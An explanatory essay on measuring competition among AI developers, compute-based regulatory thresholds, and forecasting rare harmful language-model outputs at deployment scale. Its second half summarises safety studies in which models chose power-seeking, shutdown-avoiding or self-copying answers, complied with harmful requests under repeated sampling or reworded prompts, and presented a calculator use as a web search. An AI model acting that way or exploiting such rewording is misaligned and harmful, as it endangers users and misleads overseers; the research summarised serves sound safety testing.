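The 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, found that the top model's lead over the tenth in Chatbot Arena ratings had shrunk from 11.9 per cent to 5.4 per cent in about a year. The direction is informative, but the percentages are hard to interpret because these ratings have no natural zero. If the top model has 1,400 points and the tenth has 1,325, the lead is 5.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 3.1 per cent without changing any of the predicted win rates.

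The difference in points has a clearer meaning. In a rating system of this kind, a model that is d points ahead should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 61 per cent for a lead of 75 points. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a leader's share or a Herfindahl index from capability scores, since points on such a scale do not add up to a total.

A gap in scores can also be converted into time. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. On Lee's list, the best model leads the next two by 2 and 4 points, or about 7 and 15 weeks at that rate. Companies with similar abilities can still have very different resources. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used almost three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI.

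### Models close to the largest training run

The largest training run is a real version of the opening example. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* calculates the largest run's share of each year's recorded training compute. GPT-3 had 46 per cent of the total in 2020, and GPT-4o had about 10 per cent in 2024, although it used about 120 times as much compute. The share did not fall steadily, as it rose from 15 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2023. The database covers only notable models and its data for 2024 are incomplete, so the true share was probably lower.

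The larger this share, the fewer others can compete at the same scale. If one run has 46 per cent of the total, at most one other can be as large, but if it has 10 per cent, up to nine others can.

The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* relies on a pattern in how developers divided training compute between models of different sizes from 2017 to 2023. Each tenfold size class received about ten times as much compute as the class below. Its models were also about ten times as large, so each class contained roughly the same number of models. This corresponds to a tail index close to zero, cut off at the largest run. About 90 per cent of all training compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Only rivals of similar size can reduce the leader's share much, because even thousands of additional small models would add little to the total.

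The number of such rivals has grown, but they make up a smaller share of the field. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that the number of notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by 11 per cent a year since 2010. The number of all notable models has grown by about 20 per cent a year.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The same regularity explains why a fixed legal threshold, such as the European Union's 10^25 operations, applies to more and more models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, total AI computing grows about fourfold a year, so the largest run moves another 0.6 of a factor of ten away from the threshold each year. Each full factor of ten between them contains about 15 new models a year. The yearly number of new models above the threshold should therefore rise by about

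15 × 0.6 = 9

each year. The median forecast nearly matches this, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative number accelerates, but more slowly than an exponential would.

With a higher threshold, the same pattern appears later. The number of models above 10^26 operations is forecast to rise from 7 at the end of 2025 to 81 (90 per cent interval 45 to 148) at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's forecast is somewhat higher, with about 80 models at the end of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

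A relative threshold avoids this growth. If a law applied to every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with no trend. A regulator could plan its staffing around a steady number like this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests fixing the threshold for three months at a time, so that developers know in advance whether it applies to them.

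A relative threshold has two serious drawbacks. It would stop covering new models of a given size once somebody trained one more than ten times as large, though the smaller models would be just as dangerous. It also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run, which developers now seldom publish. A fixed threshold is better if the danger depends on what a model can do, provided the regulator revises it as algorithms improve. A relative one makes more sense for finding the few models that might have new abilities.

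### Costly runs and fast followers

Whether AI as a whole has recently become more or less concentrated depends on the measure. Chip ownership and chip use became more concentrated during 2025. But the largest run's share of training compute was much lower in 2024 than in 2020, and the top chatbot ratings had moved closer to each other. These findings support two opposing forecasts.

One forecast is that the cost of the largest training run will drive rivals out. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 to need $200 billion of hardware if recent trends continue, and very few companies could pay that. The other forecast is that followers will undo any concentration. Cheaper models usually match the frontier within a year, so a company can offer almost the same product without paying for a record run.

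The two make different predictions for 2030. The first two rows below use model counts from Epoch AI's extreme scenarios and the size distribution described above.

| | If cost drives rivals out | If followers keep up |
|---|---|---|
| New models a year within a factor of ten of the largest | about 3 | up to 56 |
| Largest run's share of training compute | about half | as low as 5% |
| Lead of the best model over its rivals | grows to a year or more | stays at weeks or months |
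| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of chip use | towards 80% | near or below 20% |

In those scenarios, the higher record goes with the lower concentration. Investment in the biggest cluster stops at $30 billion in the scenario where only about three models a year come close to the largest, and reaches $1 trillion in the one where 56 do. Epoch AI chose the combinations to produce extreme model counts, so they aren't evidence that a higher record will go with lower concentration, but they show that a forecast of the record would not be enough to predict concentration.

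The cost argument currently has a weakness, because the final training run is a small part of what a leading company spends. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, more than 30 times the cost of training Grok 4. A rival that could afford only the run would lack the chips for experiments and for serving customers. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's computing power that year.

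This also limits what fast followers can achieve. A company that copies a leading model cheaply still needs enough chips to run it for millions of people. Customers may also prefer the leading model even if it is only slightly better. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI judged open-weight rivals to be "not too far behind in quality". The most likely outcome is therefore a mixture in which many developers can build a model close to the best one, but a few companies serve most users and control most of the computing power. The record for the largest run would keep rising in that case, as it would in the other two.

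## Rare language-model behaviours at large scale

A developer may test a language model on thousands of prompts before releasing it, but users can then send it billions. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A failure that happens once in 10 million messages would probably not appear in a test of a million, but it would happen about 250 times a day among 2.5 billion daily messages. The worst output users receive will therefore almost certainly be worse than anything the developer saw in testing.

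The extremes are much safer to extrapolate here because the model stays the same and only the number of prompts grows, whereas the forecasts of the most capable AI model compared successive models.

### A line through the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast the worst case from a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal hundreds of times and then a harmful answer. Each prompt therefore has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can measure p even for prompts that have never produced that behaviour. The forecast has four steps.

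1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the same source as the future ones, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

   ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

The second step converts probabilities into scores because a line through the raw probabilities would soon rise above 1, the maximum possible probability. The scores have no upper limit, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. A straight line in the third step means the scores have an exponential tail (a shape parameter of zero). Extreme value theory makes this plausible for many distributions but does not guarantee it.

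On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor, which is 2 in this invented example.

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts will almost certainly see no failures, but a million prompts should include one that produces a failure a third of the time.

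A developer who knew the average p could multiply it by the number of prompts to get the expected number of bad outputs. In this example the average is about 6 in a million, and about 99 per cent of it comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000. A test of 1,000 prompts contains only about one of those, so the average measured in the test would usually be far too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

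Jones and colleagues used machine-written prompts to test whether models would give instructions for 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant. They measured how likely the model was to pick multiple-choice answers in which it gained power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. Most forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict behaviour across 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

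The method was compared with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts. Each error in the table is the average distance between forecast and outcome, measured in factors of ten.

| What they forecast | Top ten scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a set level, dangerous substances | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
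| Chance of at least one bad output, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Forecasts of how common bad prompts are were clearly more accurate when based on extreme prompts than on typical ones. The advantage was smaller for forecasts of the single worst prompt, which had an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. These forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

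Measuring a small p by sampling requires many answers, so in most of these tests Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword. In a smaller trial with sampled answers, they correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the highest p would exceed one half.

The longest forecasts covered about a 1,000-fold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of ChatGPT messages would be more than a million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such volumes, but nobody has checked a forecast over that large an increase.

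### Many attempts at the same prompt

Scale also matters when somebody tries one prompt over and over. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how the share of mathematics and programming problems that a model solves at least once changes with k, the number of attempts per problem. On programming problems, a small model's share rose from 0.02 per cent with one attempt to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On real software faults, a larger model's share rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The logarithm of the share often followed a power law in k, though some curves fitted poorly.

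The power law is odd, because for any one problem with success rate p, the chance of no success in k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the power law comes from differences between problems. Suppose, for example, 90 per cent of problems are easy, with a p of 10 per cent, and the other 10 per cent are hard, with a p of 0.1 per cent.

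| Attempts at each prompt | Easy prompts with a success | Hard prompts with a success | All prompts still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 0.0005% |

Between 10 and 100 attempts the easy prompts are used up, and progress slows sharply because almost all the remaining prompts are hard. With just two types of prompt, the last column eventually drops steeply, but the slow decline continues if some harder prompts always remain. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law k^(−b) appears when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. This also explains why failures fell faster than a power law for one version of Llama 3, which complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts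 and so had no very hard prompts.

Forecasts for repeated attempts therefore depend on the prompts with the smallest p, while the method of Jones and colleagues depends on those with the largest, so a good fit at one end of the distribution is no evidence of a good fit at the other.

A straight line also works badly for repeated attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that lines fitted to a few attempts sometimes predicted success rates above 100 per cent. One reason is that the points come from the same sample and so are not independent, which is also a problem when fitting a regression to a running maximum. The researchers got better forecasts by estimating how the chance of success per attempt varies between problems and making more attempts at the hard ones. Their data had 10,000 attempts per problem,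 too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

Safety tests that take one answer per prompt miss much of the risk from rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74 per cent at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request. The risk in practice also depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

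### Why extrapolation can work here

The developer has one fixed model, can draw many prompts from the same source as the future ones, and knows roughly how many will come. Forecasters of the two-hour marathon had none of these advantages. The developer also measures every prompt in the test, not just those that set a record.

Even then, the tail may not be straight. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the toxicity of four models' responses. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, perturbing one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The raw toxicity scores, which cannot exceed 1, misleadingly suggested very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed the limit, the estimated shapes ranged from about zero to −0.18. These results are fairly favourable to straight-line forecasts, though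 a shape below zero would make such forecasts too high. Zhou's scores were also not elicitation probabilities.

A more serious problem arises when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse examples, it was about 60 times too low, although the forecast covered only eight times as many prompts as the test.

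This can happen even when both sets come from the same source. Suppose that 0.3 per cent of prompts are of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 44 prompts has an 88 per cent chance of containing none of them, while 900 later prompts have a 93 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, a line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts. The remedy is a larger test or a deliberate search for unusual prompts, because fitting a better curve to the same results cannot make up for the missing kind.

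### Different users, deliberate searches and new models

Users may also change after the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI measured how much this matters for fairly common failures. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, about 1.3 million in total, had a new model write the next response, and counted the bad responses. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, changes in the conversations would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error.

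Older prompts from a different group of users worked less well but were still informative. OpenAI reported that 95 per cent of forecasts made with public chats collected in 2023 and 2024 were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

Those results concern failures common enough to be counted. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit on how rare a failure the method can detect. For very rare failures, a developer still has to extrapolate or find a way to make them more frequent in testing.

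The forecast is even less reliable when people deliberately search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request and one model, the chance of a harmful answer was 1 in 5,000 with the original wording and 45 per cent with the worst of 25 rewordings, which cuts the expected number of attempts needed from 5,000 to about two. An attacker can learn from each refusal and look for such wordings, so the attempts are not independent and do not come from the same distribution as the tested prompts. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt. A developer could instead treat each complete search as one draw, but would then need a large sample of realistic searches.

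A model update can change every elicitation probability, so the developer has to measure them again. It can also introduce behaviours that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures, and the company paused access while it built new tests. A forecast based on scores for known behaviours would not have predicted them.

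### Making rare failures more frequent

Several methods from 2026 measure small probabilities with far fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

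Angell and colleagues estimate the actual risk of a harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly had to use the probability of a fixed text. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results. But they split a set of reworded requests at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests, and the unseen part was only 2.3 times as large as the part used for the estimates.

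Altering a model requires access to its internal numbers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model by repeatedly moving sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test. The danger seems manageable for a model that writes text in isolation, but it is a good reason to prefer extrapolation for a model that can act on real systems.

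Their own solution is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and made the worst leak far less likely. The training needed a safeguard, because a version without one also improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.
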